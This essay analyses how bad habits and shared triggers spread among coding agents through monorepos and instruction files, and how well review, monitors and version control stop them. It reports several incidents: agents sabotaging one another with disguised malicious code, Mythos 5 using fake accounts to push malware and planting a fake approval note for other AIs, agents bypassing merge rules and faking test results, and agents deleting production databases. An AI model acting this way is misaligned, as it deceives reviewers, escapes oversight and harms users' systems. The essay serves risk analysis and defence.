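The best-known example is Google's monorepo, which Google engineers Rachel Potvin and Josh Levenberg described in *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* (2016). In January 2015, more than 25,000 developers shared its roughly two billion lines of code. On a typical workday, people made about 16,000 changes and automated systems made another 24,000. Software was making most of the changes long before coding agents existed, though it followed fixed rules.

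Most developers at Google work on a single main line of code, the trunk. They merge small changes into it often, instead of developing a feature on a separate branch for weeks. In such a repository, other agents can be working with one agent's code within hours.

Google also keeps only one version of most libraries, which prevents version conflicts. For example, if a program uses libraries B and C, and B needs an old version of library D while C needs a new one, the program may not build. But with only one version, anyone who changes D must also repair whatever the change breaks.

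Some changes affect a company's whole codebase, such as replacing an outdated function everywhere it appears. A Google tool called Rosie splits a large edit into smaller patches, tests each one, sends it to the people responsible for that code, and merges it if they approve. An agent with a similar tool could put the same mistake into thousands of files without influencing any other agent.

A monorepo also gives agents more code to copy. An agent that can search a whole company's code may use an unrelated team's code as a template.

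The same structure makes problems easier to find and repair. The build system tracks which programs depend on a library, so it can run their tests when the library changes. Google's system can automatically undo a change that breaks many builds. Each part of the code has listed owners who must approve changes to it. Correcting a shared library fixes every program that calls it, but doesn't fix code that agents have pasted into their own files.

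Whether a monorepo makes things worse overall depends on how quickly someone notices a bad change. In an invented example, a bad change reaches 200 programs in a monorepo, and an engineer fixes it in two hours, for 400 program-hours of exposure. In separate repositories, perhaps only 50 programs would adopt the change, but their teams might take a week each to fix it, for a total of 8,400. If nobody notices the change in the monorepo for a month, its total rises to 144,000, and all 200 programs are vulnerable at the same time.

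### Why an AI company's codebase may be the worst case

AI companies use their own agents heavily. The trading platform Webull reported, citing Anthropic's August 2026 risk assessment, that Claude writes a large majority of the code Anthropic merges into its production codebases. These agents are likely to run on a few closely related models, which makes them more likely to fail in the same ways.

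The code they work on makes this more dangerous. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) described how the company used Claude Mythos Preview in research, model training, security and product safeguards. A mistake in the training code could affect later models, and a mistake in the monitoring code could hide other mistakes. Anthropic rated its data review and monitoring as only a weak safeguard against a model poisoning its successors' training data. It rated monitoring as a moderate safeguard against backdoors in code.

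At Anthropic, people review changes to shared codebases before merging them, and a Claude model looks for errors, obvious security flaws and differences between a change's stated purpose and what it does. Automated tests also check that security rules hold, for example that two machines that should never exchange traffic cannot do so. Such a test would catch an agent that switched off certificate checking, if someone had written one for that case. Research code is merged into the main codebase less consistently, so these checks cover it less well.

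An AI company is probably the worst case for harm that builds up through future models. But a bank or a hospital software company could more directly cause a billion dollars of damage in one event, and it might have no staff looking for odd behaviour in its agents.

### Goals that favour their own spread

*The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, by Alex Mallen of Redwood Research (May 2025), presents the most ambitious version of the worry. An agent in an unusual situation might come to care about gaining long-term influence. Future agents that share this goal would help achieve it, so the agent would have a reason to pass it on. Such goals are therefore more likely to spread than goals that end with the task.

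To pass on a goal, an agent needs something that later agents will read. Mallen calls this long-term memory, a term that includes shared codebases and workplace chat as well as purpose-built memory stores. In one example, an agent that dislikes how its company treats AI systems leaves a note encouraging later agents to improve that treatment. After many such notes, a mild and occasional concern might become a reason to take control of the company.

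In a May 2026 post for Redwood Research, Mallen argued that this could happen at a lower level of ability than deception during training. A model that acquires a dangerous goal in training has to hide it from tests and still act on it later, whereas a model that first develops the goal in real use had nothing to hide during those tests. An agent might also avoid having to persuade other agents by tampering with their instructions or the servers that run them.

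The argument about self-propagation is sound, but it covers only one part of the reproduction number, R = n × a × w × m. Self-propagation gives an agent a reason to write the goal down, which raises w. It doesn't make readers more willing to adopt the goal, so a may stay low or even fall, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated self-copying as a reason to refuse a payload. Tampering with servers would avoid this obstacle, but it requires much more skill than leaving a note in a repository.

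It is also uncertain whether any agent would have misaligned goals to spread. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos Preview had coherent misaligned goals, though it could not rule out goals that appear only in rare situations. In 2025, Mallen called the risk of such goals spreading between agents speculative, because there were no clear examples and nobody knew what medium they would spread through. By May 2026, Mallen considered it the most plausible route to consistently hostile AI in the near future, but still "quite unlikely right now". The main example was a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself MechaHitler on X, and that behaviour spread through public posts, not code.

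Most of this doesn't apply to reckless agents. An agent that only wants its tests to pass doesn't care what later agents value. Mallen also mentions a less deliberate route, in which agents continue a bad tendency they see in shared code. That route does apply to reckless agents, but Mallen expects any such tendency in current models to be fairly minor or easy to notice.

### A sudden turn without a lasting goal

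In August 2026, Anderson argued that one feature of an AI company's monorepo could make many agents misbehave at once. The feature might be a hidden trigger that somebody planted in training, a subtle association in the text, or an unusually persuasive idea. This version assumes less about the agents, because none would need to coordinate with the others or have a goal that lasts beyond its current task.

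A monorepo clearly can expose many agents to the same text, at least if the text is in a top-level instruction file or a widely used library. There is also good evidence that agents on the same model respond similarly to the same text, and that stored text can change how they work.

It is much less certain that ordinary text in a codebase can make agents do something severely harmful. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, agents copied common security flaws but did not attack anything. Anderson relies mainly on OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, in which agents cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue an attack. But Anderson acknowledges that those agents were probably already looking for ways to cheat, and that correlated failures are less risky than agents deliberately plotting together.

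This version applies to reckless agents with little change. One line could lead hundreds of them to take the same dangerous shortcut, even if none of them attempts a takeover, which is the outcome that most concerns Anderson.

A shared instruction file can also spread a bad behaviour faster than in Mallen's version. Suppose a behaviour starts with one agent and the number of new adopters doubles each day. After a week, 255 agents have adopted it, and people have had seven days to notice. If 255 agents instead load a bad instruction file in the same hour, all of them may have acted on it before anyone looks.

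The same text can also affect the agents meant to catch the problem. A monitor that loads the repository's instruction file may accept the shortcut because the file recommends it. Anderson therefore wants monitors to run on different models, ideally from different families. Mallen suggests monitors that can't read the shared memory, but notes that they may miss bad actions because they lack context. The two measures work well together, since a different model could still accept the same misleading instruction.

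### Anthropic's case that people would notice

In its April assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic addressed the concern that a harmful goal could spread between agents. An agent that picked up such a goal could try to pass it on by editing code, sending internal messages or asking users to post on its behalf, but automated monitors or employees see much of the text in these channels. Anthropic argued that if a large piece of unusual information reached hundreds of agents over a few days, at least one person would probably come across it, and that early attempts to spread it would likely fail visibly.

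How convincing this is depends on how strange the text looks. Suppose 300 agents each have a human supervisor, and each supervisor has an independent 1% chance of noticing the problem. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The 1% figure might be realistic for a manifesto about AI supremacy. For a dull line about what to do when a connection fails, each supervisor's chance might be 0.1%, which would make the chance that at least one notices about 26%.

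Anthropic's argument was about complex plans and unusual text that might make a model misaligned. It is much less reassuring about reckless agents, because a harmful shortcut can fit into one ordinary sentence. Anthropic's own experience is also a reason to be cautious about the phrase "a few days", because agents passed doubts to one another in a shared notebook for three days before anyone noticed.

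Anthropic conceded that agents might find channels that nobody monitors, write text that people can't interpret, or pass ideas to one another on the open internet. It also conceded that much of the monitoring happens after an agent has acted, which helps mainly with slow attacks and reversible damage.

Mallen largely agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos Preview, mainly because the model was not good enough at carrying out long plans in secret. But Mallen expected later models to gain that ability soon, and did not think a clean record with weaker models would then be enough reassurance. Anthropic also did not return to the subject in its later sections, including its overall assessment of risk, so Mallen asked the company to treat spread between agents as a separate route to catastrophe.

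#### What the assessments leave out

Anthropic's April assessment only partly covered reckless agents. It included harmful side effects of misaligned actions, even unintended ones, but excluded honest mistakes. It would therefore cover an agent that knowingly switched off a security check, but probably not one that copied an insecure function because it matched the surrounding code. Hundreds of agents could make that same mistake.

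Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was occasionally reckless when it met a technical obstacle, ignoring instructions and taking actions that could have damaging side effects. Anthropic thought it possible, though unlikely, that an extreme case would leave a permanent vulnerability in its systems. The model was usually open about what it was doing. It tried to hide such actions, or was dishonest about them, in fewer than 0.0002% of its outputs. This openness should make a reckless agent easier to catch than a secretive one, as long as the people or monitors who see the action recognise it as a problem.

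#### The August report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) set out a longer argument covering Mythos 5 and a more capable model for internal use. The company argued that its models were unlikely to be good at evading oversight, and that harm from unknown "context-dependent" misalignment was low. Anderson worries about this kind of misalignment, which is bad behaviour that appears only in situations too narrow for testing to have reliably found it.

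Anthropic also argued that it would probably catch a misbehaving model before the harm became catastrophic, because the model would misbehave more than once. The April assessment had worked through a simple case. If a model attacks independently with probability p at each of n good opportunities, it is most likely to attack exactly once when p = 1/n. Even then, the probability that it attacks either never or at least twice is

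$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{n-1}$$

This is about 56% for three opportunities and approaches 63% as n grows. A model therefore can't reliably limit itself to a single attack, and each additional attack gives the monitors another chance to catch it.

A shared trigger breaks the assumption that the attacks are independent. If one line sets off 50 agents, the monitors have 50 chances to catch something, so detection may be almost certain. But the agents may all act at almost the same time. The argument is still a reason to expect Anthropic to find out, but a much weaker reason to expect it to find out early enough.

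Mowshowitz doubts even the first part, because Anthropic already sees and tolerates some minor misbehaviour, so a more serious kind might not stand out. Mowshowitz also points to an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times. Anthropic did not discover that some of them had hacked real websites until events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records.

Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It also listed as a limitation that context-dependent misalignment might be more harmful and harder to find than it expects. But the eight routes to catastrophe in the August report do not include spread between agents, which Mallen had asked for in May. Anderson found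 the estimates of present risk broadly reasonable, but thought that Anthropic underestimated very widespread correlated failures and that many of its arguments would not hold for more capable models.

#### METR's review

In October, METR published an outside assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, which they attributed mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

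The review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions after Anthropic's feedback.

METR's judgement weakens Anthropic's answer on monitoring and review, the part that matters most for reckless agents. Limited capabilities are a good reason to doubt that a model could secretly spread a long-term plan through a codebase. But many agents could still take the same bad shortcut, since that requires no secrecy and little skill, and protection against it depends much more on monitoring and review.

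### When shared code sets agents against each other

Mallen and Anderson both say shared code could make agents behave alike. It can also create conflict between them, because a codebase can be in only one state at a time and agents working for different people may have incompatible instructions.

Anthropic tested this in August 2026, after seeing similar behaviour in real use. Three agents running the same model each had to migrate the same Python backend to a different programming language. The agents started with no information about one another. The researchers watched them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

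All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed competing programs, and deployed malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Some of this code could copy itself. An Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's watchdog would leave it alone.

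Outcomes varied greatly between models. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking out the others or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. Agents that reached a truce often removed their malicious code, apologised in commit messages or text files, and asked a person to intervene.

The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended, so it doesn't reflect harm done earlier in a run. In some runs, a Mythos 5 agent won by force before it reversed course and agreed to a truce. On a real production system, customers might have lost service in the meantime. In several runs, the agents held a tournament to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. One agent privately looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language.

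These agents failed in the same way even though they had different goals. Each drew the same wrong conclusion about the others and responded with similar tactics, which escalated the conflict. Using the same model therefore doesn't ensure that agents cooperate, and it may mean that none of them backs down first.

Conflict between agents could slow the spread of a bad habit, because an agent that needs certificate checks on will undo the work of one that switches them off. In the formula for R, this lowers m, the chance that a change gets into the main code and stays there. Poor coordination also lowers m. When Anthropic had swarms of up to 80 agents build a game in a shared repository, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened hundreds of pull requests but merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely by keeping to their own files. Sonnet 5 merged a high proportion and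 also worked on files that other agents had written. As models get better at sharing code, this accidental protection may weaken.

The migration experiment was an extreme case because the agents had administrator access to a shared machine and nobody had to approve their changes. In a monorepo with ownership rules like Google's, all three migrations would have gone to the same owners, who could have noticed the contradiction before merging any of them.

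## Whether human review stops harmful changes

When tests miss a harmful change, the person who reads the pull request before merging it may be the only one who can notice. In the formula for R, review lowers m, the chance that a change gets into the main code and stays there. Review can therefore stop a bad habit from spreading even if agents keep writing it down, as long as reviewers catch enough of the copies.

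### The share that review must stop

Let R₀ be the reproduction number without review and c the share of harmful writes that review stops. Only the remaining share, 1 − c, reaches later agents, so

$$R = R_0(1-c)$$

The habit dies out if R is below 1, which requires

$$c > 1-\frac{1}{R_0}$$

To bring R below 1, review has to stop more than half of the harmful changes if R₀ is 2, and more than 90% if R₀ is 10. A few percentage points can matter a lot near that limit. If R₀ is 10 and review catches 95% of harmful changes, R is 0.5 and the habit reaches about two agents on average, including the first. If review catches 85%, R is 1.5 and the habit can keep spreading.

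The catch rate c is the share of all harmful changes, including those nobody looks at, that reviewers stop. If reviewers look at a share v of the changes and stop a share d of the harmful ones they see, then c = v × d. For example, reviewers who stop every harmful change they see but look at only half of the changes stop only half of the harmful ones.

An average catch rate can also hide a bad habit that continues to spread. Suppose ten bad habits each have an R₀ of 5, and reviewers always catch nine of them but never the tenth. The average catch rate is 90%, which would reduce R to 0.5 if it applied to every habit, but the tenth habit still spreads with an R of 5. The habits that survive review will tend to be the ones that look ordinary.

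### How much agent-written code people review

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in fairly popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review. AI tools alone reviewed most of the others, and a person took part in reviewing only about 16% of all the pull requests.

How often people review agents' changes seems to depend largely on the project. In projects that also had pull requests written by people, a person reviewed about 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of the human-written ones. But about 26% of people's comments on agents' changes were commands to an AI tool, compared with less than 2% of their comments on human-written changes. The data include pull requests that nobody merged, so we can't tell from them how much unreviewed code ended up in the projects.

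*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, the share had fallen close to the rate for human-written changes, about 14%. But if 14% of harmful changes escaped review and reviewers caught all the rest, R would stay below 1 only if R₀ was below about 7.

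It is also unclear who should count as a reviewer. In the same study, the developer who had started the agent was the only reviewer of 40.1% of agents' pull requests; the comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. That developer knows the task well but probably wants it finished. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' changes get more independent review than people's if this developer counts as independent, and less if not. Agents' changes were also merged several times faster.

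#### Whether reviewers become less careful

Reviewers may pay less attention as they get used to agents. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared each person's earlier and later reviews for 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents. The data covered 11,429 reviews over seven months. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of people's reviews.

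The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think this mostly reflects a growing queue, and that people spent less time reading. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports the same pattern and finds that the size of the changes did not explain it either.

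The agents may have improved. All four main products received updates during 2025, and better code would deserve more approvals and need fewer comments. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of quality, so they couldn't rule this out. Some evidence also suggests that people review AI-generated code more than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code.

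These results are compatible with the rise in coverage that Agarwal and colleagues found. People could be reviewing more of the agents' changes while reading each one less closely, which would raise v and lower d. None of these studies measured d, because measuring it requires knowing which changes were harmful.

Many developers appear to commit some AI-generated code without checking it. In a survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, only 48% said they always verify AI-generated code before committing it, and 38% said it takes more effort to review than a colleague's code.

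The amount of code may be the biggest obstacle to human review. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that it merges more than 30,000 changes a day. At ten minutes per change, reviewing them all would take more than 625 people working eight hours a day.

### Approvals submitted by agents

A recorded approval doesn't always mean that a person approved the change. Manji, the technical lead of a London startup that builds software for credit funds, studied 786 pull requests that the company merged over twelve weeks. The company was preparing for a security audit and required somebody other than the author to approve each change. From 3 October 2026, all 263 merges into the main code, excluding routine bot updates, met this requirement.

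But for 71 of those merges, or 27%, the only approval was one that a coding agent had submitted through Manji's account. Sometimes the agent passed on Manji's decision, and sometimes Manji had left the decision to agents told to review the change critically. Neither GitHub nor Manji recorded which was which. Studies that count reviews from human accounts, such as the one by Duma and colleagues, may therefore overstate how much reviewing people do.

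Agents also got around the rule. In the days before 3 October, they switched enforcement off for individual merges, and a merge script recorded failed tests as passing. Later, an agent merged a chain of pull requests through unprotected branches in under a minute. These cases come from one small company whose lead ran many agents at once, so the 27% may not be typical. Still, an agent with an administrator's account can turn off the rule meant to stop it. Giving agents their own accounts, without the power to approve changes or alter the rules, would prevent most of this.

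The company's two engineers both said their reviews had mattered when they tested a change against something outside the changed lines. A reviewer who reads only those lines could easily accept a disabled certificate check as a sensible fix for a failing connection, but one who asks what the program connects to would probably object.

### Whether instruction files get the same scrutiny

A harmful line in an instruction file can reach far more agents than the same mistake in one program, so reviewers need to catch a larger share of such lines. Limited evidence suggests that people rarely discuss these files. Dos Santos and colleagues traced 760 commits (recorded changes) to 100 instruction files and found 383 linked pull requests. Only 17 of these, about 4%, contained a substantive human discussion of the file, and only two of those discussions concerned problems with its contents.

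A reviewer may read a file carefully and approve it without comment, so the true rate of scrutiny may be higher than 4%. The study also didn't compare instruction files with ordinary code, which may get little discussion too, so it doesn't show whether people review instruction files less carefully.

There are other reasons to expect reviewers to miss harmful changes to instruction files. An instruction file is plain text, so a project's tests usually don't exercise it. A new line often looks like harmless advice, and it may arrive in a pull request with hundreds of lines of code that seem more important. Its effects appear later, in other agents' work, which the reviewer of the original line may never see.

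A company can deal with this with fairly little effort by requiring a named person to approve every change to its instruction files, as owners do for code at Google. There are far fewer of these files than code files, so people can realistically review all of them carefully, even if they can't do the same for all the code.

### Pressure on maintainers

Reviewers also have to resist arguments from a change's author. In July 2026 cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*.

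In the worst run, Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that a real open-source project was connected to the exercise. It submitted malicious code disguised as a bug fix and later used a second false identity to vouch for it. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student looking for projects to contribute to, noticed the malicious code and posted a warning. The agent replied from both accounts that the change was safe.

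Demir told Reuters that these replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone" (Carrier Management, 2026). After checking with Anthropic's Claude chatbot, Demir maintained the accusation, and the project's maintainer rejected the change.

Review worked in this case, even though the agent that wrote the change was trying to deceive the reviewer. But an outsider who happened to be looking at the project that week helped. AISI said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Willison (2026) describes an illustration from AISI's technical report showing that the agent had also left a fake message telling the next AI agent that the change was already approved. An agent with permission to merge might have treated that message as genuine.

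The exercise was unusual because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and a faulty prompt had ruled out the intended solution. Anthropic later analyzed the episode and still called it "a serious failure of alignment", because the model continued after it was told its targets were real. Constantin reports that newer models began the same attack far less often in replays.

Gooding's *UK Cyber Test* contrasts this case with the malicious package that Mythos 5 published on PyPI during one of Anthropic's exercises. Nobody had to approve that package before other systems could install it. Human review of a project's code offers no protection if an agent can publish without going through that review.

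#### The xz backdoor

Similar pressure on a maintainer succeeded in the xz backdoor of 2024. The program xz compresses files, and most Linux systems include it. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years making useful changes. Meanwhile, other accounts, probably fake, complained that the maintainer was too slow and should accept help. The maintainer, an unpaid volunteer, eventually let Jia Tan publish releases.

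In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions of XZ Utils containing a hidden backdoor that could have given an attacker access to a great many servers. These versions reached test editions of several Linux distributions, including Debian and Fedora. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by chance in late March while investigating why remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. Few production systems had installed the bad versions by then.

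The two attacks differ mainly in how much trust the attacker had. Mythos 5 was using new accounts and needed a stranger's approval, whereas Jia Tan could approve and publish changes. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics had the strongest influence on whether a change was merged. A company's own agents often work through a trusted developer's account, so their position is closer to Jia Tan's than to Mythos 5's.

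But the xz backdoor is weak evidence about reckless agents, because a patient attacker deliberately hid the code. An agent that takes a shortcut to pass a test usually leaves it where a reviewer can see it.

The news site It's FOSS reports that an AI agent submitted an incorrect fix to the project that makes Fedora's installer. When a maintainer objected, the agent kept posting generated replies until the maintainer gave in and merged the change. The team later reversed it, but two related changes had already gone out in a release. A maintainer has to spend time checking each reply, and an agent can write another plausible one in seconds.

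### AI reviewers

AI tools can solve the problem of coverage by reading every change. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that they will replace human inspection altogether. Their detection rates vary between tests. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 vulnerable pieces of their own code and recognised 70 (78.7%) as vulnerable, compared with 69.9% in the test by Sun and colleagues.

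These figures probably overstate what the same models would catch in practice, because the models were asked to look for problems in short pieces of code that all had one. A model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%, so the results don't measure false alarms, which could make people ignore the tool. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, studied 3,109 pull requests and found that most AI reviewers' comments were noisy. Developers merged 45.2% of the changes that only AI tools had reviewed and 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed. Developers may just abandon changes that no person takes an interest in, so the gap doesn't show that AI tools are stricter.

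Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested AI reviewers on a broader set of mistakes by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of work written by a Claude model, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the work together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model together found 56.7%.

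The other model's ability may explain the difference more than its independence does, because the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by the other company's model. A cheaper outside model did no better than the author's own model. Song is the study's only author, the models are no longer the newest, and two thirds of the material was not code, so the exact percentages may not apply to current coding agents.

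Each catch rate corresponds to a highest value of R₀ at which review alone would stop a habit from spreading, 1/(1 − c):

| Reviewer | Share of flaws found | Spread stops if R₀ is below |
|---|---|---|
| Author's model, two reviews (Song) | 42.7% | 1.7 |
| Author's model and another model (Song) | 56.7% | 2.3 |
| Agent asked about its own copied flaw (Sun and colleagues) | 69.9% | 3.3 |
| Author's model asked about security (*Broken by Default*) | 78.7% | 4.7 |

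The last column assumes that a project blocks every change in which the reviewer finds a flaw, and that the reviewer detects the harmful habit as well as it detected flaws in the test. None of these reviewers alone would be enough to stop the spread if R₀ were 10.

#### Shared blind spots

A reviewer that runs on the same model as the author can catch some of the author's mistakes, such as leaving out a check that the model can identify as necessary. But if the author misunderstood the task, the reviewer is likely to misunderstand it too and approve the result.

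Even *The End of Code Review* concedes that models from one family may overlook the same problems when reviewing code as when writing it. It proposes using several reviewers, preferably running on different models, and accepting a change only if all of them approve it.

Suppose, for illustration, that two reviewers each miss 30% of harmful changes. If their misses are independent, 9% of harmful changes get past both, which is just good enough for an R₀ of 10. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the share that gets past both rises to 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 19.5%, which is good enough only for an R₀ below about 5. Much of a second reviewer's value therefore depends on it making different mistakes from the first.

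A harmful change can contain instructions addressed to an AI reviewer, and a bad line in the project's instruction file can mislead that reviewer as easily as it can mislead a monitor. A person would be less likely to treat the file as an order, so human review is most valuable for the files that AI reviewers obey.

### When imperfect review is enough

Defenders of review can reply that it only has to keep R below 1, and that every new copy of a habit gives reviewers another chance to catch it. This is a good argument when R₀ is low. A person and a competent AI reviewer together could probably stop an ordinary shortcut with an R₀ of 2 or 3, at least if they look at every change. A reviewer who recognises a habit in one change may also search for other copies.

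The reply is much weaker when a few files have most of the readers. Suppose each adopter writes one copy of a habit. In 99 cases out of 100, the copy goes into a file that no other agent reads. In the other case, it goes into a file that 10,000 agents load, and a tenth of them adopt the habit. R₀ is then 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.1 = 10, and review that catches 95% of copies lowers R to 0.5. But one copy that gets past review in the widely read file still produces 1,000 adopters. Keeping R below 1 therefore limits the average number of new adopters per adopter but doesn't prevent a single very large outbreak.

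With a pure shared trigger, R hardly matters, because no agent has to copy the behaviour. Reviewers get one chance to stop the original text. If agents propose 20 harmful lines a year for a widely loaded file and reviewers have an independent 95% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If 10,000 agents load one that gets through and a fifth follow it, 2,000 fail. Some triggers, such as a fault in a new version of the model, never appear in a pull request.

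Reviewers may still catch the code that those agents write. If they stop 90% of the 2,000 resulting changes, the remaining 200 would have to cause an average of $5 million in damage each to reach $1 billion. The first few rejections might also lead someone to find the bad line before most agents have acted on it. But reviewers who see that the project's own instructions recommend the shortcut may accept it everywhere, which would make their misses correlated as well.

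Reviewing pull requests also protects only against harm from merged code. An agent that deletes a database while working on its task does the damage before there is anything to review.

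## What version control can and cannot undo

If a harmful change gets past review, developers can still restore the previous version of the code. This works well for the code itself but does much less for any data, passwords or other programs that the change affected before anyone found it.

### How a revert works

Most software projects use Git, a version control program. When somebody records a change, Git stores a commit, which holds the state of all the project's files at that moment, the author, the date, a short message and the identifier of the previous commit. The chain of commits is the project's history. Git calculates each identifier from the commit's contents, including the previous identifier, so altering an old commit changes its identifier and that of every later commit. This makes it hard to rewrite a shared history unnoticed.

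At the invented company, an engineer who wants to remove the line about certificate checks first has to find the commit that added it. Git can show which commit last changed each line of a file. If the engineer knows only that a program used to be secure and no longer is, they can test a commit midway between the secure version and the current one to see which half contains the mistake, then repeat the process on that half. Searching a thousand commits this way takes about ten tests.

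The engineer then reverts the commit in Git. This adds a new commit that undoes the change, in this case by deleting the line, and keeps everything people have merged since. New agent sessions load the corrected file. All this can take only a few minutes, because the old text still exists and one edit corrects the file for every future reader.

Reverting is harder if later changes touch the same lines. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a file. One restored a saved copy of the whole file, which brought back the original text but erased what somebody else had written since. Another merged the versions, which kept later work in a different paragraph and left overlapping edits for a person to sort out. They also found that if an agent commits during an unfinished Git merge, the documented command for undoing the commit doesn't fully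 restore the state of the merge.

### What a rollback leaves in place

Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever undoes the action must already have the power to restore that state, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Version control usually meets the first two for code in a repository, but the third often fails once a change leaves the repository.

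Servers run a built copy of the code, so they keep a fault until somebody installs a corrected version. If the company has shipped the program to customers, each customer has to update too, and those who pinned the faulty version may not update for years.

A revert does not change any forks, which are separate copies of the repository that other people control, or the copies of packages that build systems keep to avoid downloading them again. Inside the company, an agent on a branch created before the revert will read the old line until someone updates the branch. Sessions already under way still have the old line in their context.

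A leaked password is harder to undo. If an agent commits one by mistake, a revert removes it from the current files but leaves it in the history, where anyone with access can find it. Developers can rewrite the history to remove it, but this doesn't help if somebody has already copied it. The only reliable fix is to replace the password so the old one stops working, and people are often slow to do this, as they were with the npm keys leaked in the second Shai-Hulud outbreak.

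Some agents also keep notes between sessions in files or databases outside the repository. An agent that noted the certificate trick there could write the line back into the guidance file after the engineer removes it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that developers can always roll back an agent's context by cutting it off at an earlier point, but rolling back stored memories requires a record of what each one influenced. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on such memory, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. The survey counted publications, so commercial products may do better.

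A revert removes only what one commit added. If 40 programs switched off certificate checks because of the line, the engineer has to find and fix each one. A text search finds exact copies but may miss the same shortcut in another programming language. If R is still above 1, any program the search missed can start the shortcut spreading again.

### Production data

Git doesn't track a live database, so a revert can't bring back deleted customer records. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues incidents involving AI agents of all kinds. Data loss was the most common harm in the 72 incidents from real use, occurring in 32 of them.

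In February 2026, Claude Code destroyed the database of an online course platform run by the engineer Alexey Grigorev. The platform used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems and keeps a list of the ones it manages. Grigorev had moved to a new computer without that list, so Terraform began to create everything a second time. The agent was deleting the duplicates when Grigorev gave it an archive from the old computer. The agent loaded the old list from the archive, which included the real platform, and then used Terraform to destroy everything on it.

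The database held two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic backups were deleted with it. Grigorev rebuilt the servers and network fairly quickly, because Terraform had a written description of them. Amazon's cloud service found a backup that Grigorev could not see, and restored the data from it 24 hours after the deletion, including 1,943,200 rows in one table (Grigorev, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, 2026). The agent had advised keeping the new project separate from the platform, but Grigorev had combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

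The second case is closer to recklessness. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Railway, the company that hosted the database, describes what happened in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was working on an unrelated problem and decided a deletion would help. It found an access key on the user's machine that covered the whole account, and used it to send the delete command directly to Railway's servers.

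Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to cancel a deletion, but a command sent this way took effect at once. It also made the backups appear to be gone. Railway keeps further disaster backups at another site, and it recovered all the data. But when another customer lost data through the same command on 13 April, Railway's staff told them the deletion was permanent (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026). Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to these commands.

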